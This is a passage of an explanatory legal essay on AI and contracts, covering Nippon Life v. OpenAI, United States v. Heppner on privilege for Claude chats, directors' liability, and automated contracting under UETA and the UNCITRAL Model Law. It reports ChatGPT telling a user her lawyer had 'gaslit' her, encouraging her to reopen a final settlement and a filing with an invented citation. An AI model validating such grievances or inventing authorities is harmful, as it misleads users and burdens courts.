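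According to the insurer, she then uploaded the lawyer's correspondence to ChatGPT, asked whether he had "gaslit" her, and received the reply that he had. She dismissed her lawyers and used the chatbot to write a motion to reopen the case. According to the National Law Review, it allegedly produced an argument that her lawyer had pressured her into signing a blank signature page. In February 2025, the court refused to reopen the case. The insurer counts more than 60 filings across two lawsuits, including a filing with an invented citation.

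Nippon Life (2026) accuses OpenAI of inducing her to break the settlement, aiding an abuse of the courts and practising law without a licence. The complaint cites Illinois decisions that define legal practice to include preparing legal documents and advising clients outside court. Read literally, those definitions would cover a tool that tells the director to accept clause 14. The insurer also alleges that OpenAI banned tailored legal advice only on 29 October 2025, after the events in the case.

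In May, OpenAI asked the judge to end the suit, arguing that the complaint should be directed at the people who misuse ChatGPT, according to Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026). *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) reports that OpenAI presents ChatGPT as a tool that widens access to justice but argues that the chatbot can't have the knowledge or intent these claims require. Kalish also reports Nippon Life's reply that it is suing the company, not the chatbot, and that OpenAI trained the model and monitored the conversations. The dispute was still pending on 9 October.

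Kalish accuses OpenAI of contradicting itself, but its two positions are more compatible than he allows, because software can draft a competent brief without intending anything. Intent also matters mainly to the claims about the settlement and the abuse of the courts. For unlicensed practice, the harder question is whether a company that sells a general writing tool is giving legal advice to everyone who uses it for legal work. Kalish notes that a second Illinois statute, passed in 1917 to stop corporations from providing legal services, looks like the more obvious fit, but the insurer didn't rely on it.

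An older case may better indicate how this will be resolved. In 1999, a federal judge in Texas ruled that *Quicken Family Lawyer*, a program that helped people fill in legal forms, amounted to practising law. The state legislature then exempted software clearly labelled as no substitute for a lawyer, and an appeals court set the ruling aside.

In an 1841 decision that Kalish quotes, an Illinois court explained the licensing rule as protection from "the mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders". But Nippon Life was Dela Torre's opponent, never ChatGPT's client, and it will receive the damages if it wins. Providers might respond by having their models refuse legal questions, which would remove a tool that could have found Schedule 3. England avoids much of this conflict by reserving only certain work, such as conducting litigation, for authorised people. Anyone there can advise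 on a supply contract, so signers have wide access to cheap advice, but often no regulator oversees it.

### Chats as evidence

A client's opponents can obtain what he types into a chatbot. Bradley Heppner, an executive charged with defrauding investors of more than $150 million, used Anthropic's Claude to prepare reports on his possible defence after learning he was under investigation. FBI agents seized about 31 of these documents when they searched his home. His lawyers argued that attorney-client privilege protected the documents because he had entered information from his lawyers into Claude and had prepared the reports to discuss with them.

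Judge Rakoff (2026), in *United States v. Heppner*, ruled that the prosecutors could read them. Privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice, and he found at least two of these three elements missing:

- Claude is not a lawyer.
- The conversations were not confidential. Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to train its models on what users typed and to disclose data to third parties, including regulators.
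- Heppner did not use Claude for the purpose of obtaining legal advice. Because his lawyers had not told him to use it, what mattered was whether he wanted legal advice from Claude itself, which disclaims giving any. Sending his lawyers the results later made no difference.

Rakoff acknowledged that the third point was perhaps closer. He relied partly on Claude's answer to prosecutors that it couldn't provide formal legal advice, which is weak evidence of what Heppner wanted when he typed his questions. But the first point was enough to decide the issue.

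Heppner also relied on the work product doctrine, which protects material prepared for litigation. Rakoff held that the doctrine's purpose is to protect lawyers' thinking, and that these documents were not prepared at the lawyers' request and did not reflect their strategy. He disagreed with an earlier decision from the same court that had protected material a party prepared without a lawyer's direction.

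The ruling comes from a trial court, so other judges don't have to follow it. O'Melveny's *S.D.N.Y. First-of-its-Kind Ruling* (2026) also points out that Heppner used the consumer version of Claude. A business account with a promise of confidentiality might overcome Rakoff's second objection, though not his first. Rakoff also suggested that if the lawyers had directed the work, Claude might arguably have counted as their agent, like an accountant who helps a lawyer understand a client's books. Bloomberg Law's *Groundbreaking AI Privilege Opinion Offers Roadmap for Counsel* warns that such direction must be genuine and documented, and that a label added afterwards won't work.

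Civil cases may turn out differently because the federal civil rule on work product covers documents prepared by a party as well as by its lawyer. AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* lists another ruling, *Warner v Gilbarco*, that protected AI-assisted work product.

Suppose that after a recall the director types to an AI, "I saw the recall paragraph but assumed the cap still applied." In an American court, the manufacturer could ask for that message and use it to defeat his claim that the website assistant misled him. If he pastes in his lawyer's email and asks whether she is right, he may lose the privilege in the email too, because Rakoff held that Heppner gave up any privilege in what he shared with Claude. He should ask his lawyer first. His chats from before the signing have little protection anyway, because he wasn't yet preparing for a lawsuit.

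### When an officer signs for a company

The director's signature generally binds the company, even if he broke an internal rule requiring legal approval, unless the manufacturer knew he had broken it. He doesn't owe the manufacturer anything personally unless he gave a guarantee, but his company may have a claim against him for signing carelessly.

In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, a statute protects directors who rely in good faith on officers, employees or experts whom the company chose with reasonable care. The statute describes experts as persons, so a chatbot's report alone probably doesn't qualify, while advice from a lawyer who used AI would. English law has no equivalent safe harbour and requires directors to exercise independent judgment and reasonable care, skill and diligence.

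In *Smith v Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court found directors grossly negligent for approving the sale of their company after a two-hour meeting, based on a 20-minute presentation and without having seen the merger agreement. An AI summary of every clause would have given them more information than that presentation did. A court would also expect less care over a routine supply contract than over the sale of a company, but this contract is less routine than it looks because a recall could bankrupt the business.

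If the director owns the freezer company, nobody is likely to bring the claim while the company is solvent, but a liquidator might after a ruinous recall. The director would then want a record showing that he had asked who pays for a recall and had read the answer in the contract.

### When software accepts

A company can also let software accept contracts without anyone looking at them. The US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute that every state except New York has adopted, calls such a program an electronic agent. Under the act, two electronic agents can form a binding contract even if no individual knew about it or reviewed the terms.

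The Act gives an individual one right to undo a mistake made while dealing with another party's electronic agent. Suppose the director orders 4,000 capacitors instead of 400 from an automated website. He can cancel the effect of the error if the site gave him no chance to prevent or correct it, he tells the seller promptly, he follows reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and he has not benefited from them. The seller can't remove this right by contract, but an "Are you sure?" screen will usually defeat it by giving the buyer a chance to correct the error. The right covers only errors that individuals make, so it doesn't apply if the freezer company's own software accepts Schedule 3.

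The United Nations' trade law commission, UNCITRAL, adopted the *Model Law on Automated Contracting* in 2024 as a template for national legislation and published it with a guide (UNCITRAL, 2025). Under the Model Law, a contract formed by an automated system is not invalid merely because no human reviewed it. Unless the parties have agreed on another procedure, the system's actions count as those of the person who uses it to carry them out, even if the result was unexpected. To identify that person, the guide suggests looking at who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The person doesn't have to know about each step.

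An optional article allows a way out. The other side can't rely on an automated act if two conditions hold:

1. The party using the system could not reasonably have expected the act.
2. The other side knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that this party did not expect it.

The manufacturer ought to realise that something is wrong if the freezer company's software offers $40 boards for 40 cents. But when the software accepts the manufacturer's standard terms, including Schedule 3, the manufacturer sees an ordinary acceptance, so the second condition fails. The first may fail too, because a company that lets software accept sixty-page contracts can expect it to miss something.

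A Singapore case shows why the wording of the second condition matters. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange led one trader's program to sell at about 250 times the market price. The exchange reversed the trades, and the Court of Appeal held that this broke its contract with the trader. Most of the judges considered what the programmer knew when he wrote the program, rather than what anyone seeing the price would have thought. Under the UNCITRAL article, a court could also ask what the trader ought to have known, and might reach the opposite result. The guide leaves judges to decide what a party "knows" when software acts for it.

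The Model Law has no force until a country enacts it. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* describes a new text meant to help Commonwealth countries adopt UNCITRAL's newer model laws, including this one. Even where the Model Law applies, it doesn't affect any claim the company may have against the software's supplier.

A human's best chance to object therefore comes before the software sends its acceptance. The freezer company can agree with its customers that no acceptance counts until a named person confirms it, and the UNCITRAL guide recognises that a contract can require human involvement. An internal rule is weaker, because customers can't see it. The company should also decide by value which contracts go to that person, because a tool that graded clause 14 green would not have flagged this contract for her.

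### Rights people don't use

Signers often believe they are bound by unfair terms when they aren't. In *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine-Print Fraud* (2020), Meirav Furth-Matzkin and Roseanna Sommers asked people about sellers who lied about a deal and put the true terms in the small print. Courts can often set such contracts aside, but respondents without legal training, unlike those with it, thought courts would enforce them as written. The small print also made people less willing to complain or take legal action.

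Tess Wilkinson-Ryan, in *The Perverse Consequences of Disclosing Standard Terms* (2017), likewise found that people were less inclined to challenge a harsh policy when it appeared in the contract. Furth-Matzkin found in an experiment that unenforceable lease clauses made tenants more likely to bear costs that the law places on the landlord. A company can therefore benefit from a term that no court would uphold. These studies mostly asked people about imagined disputes, and someone facing a large real loss might fight harder or see a lawyer.

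A chatbot can easily correct this kind of belief by telling a tenant that the law overrides her lease. Dela Torre's case shows the opposite danger. According to the insurer, her lawyer had correctly told her that the release was final, but ChatGPT encouraged her to fight it. A signer who asks whether he can get out of a contract should therefore also ask which rule lets him out and what he would have to prove.

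After a recall, the director might make the more common mistake of opening Schedule 3, seeing that its wording is against him and paying the $2 million. If the manufacturer's assistant had told him that he could owe at most $300,000, he should take the saved conversation to a lawyer before he pays.
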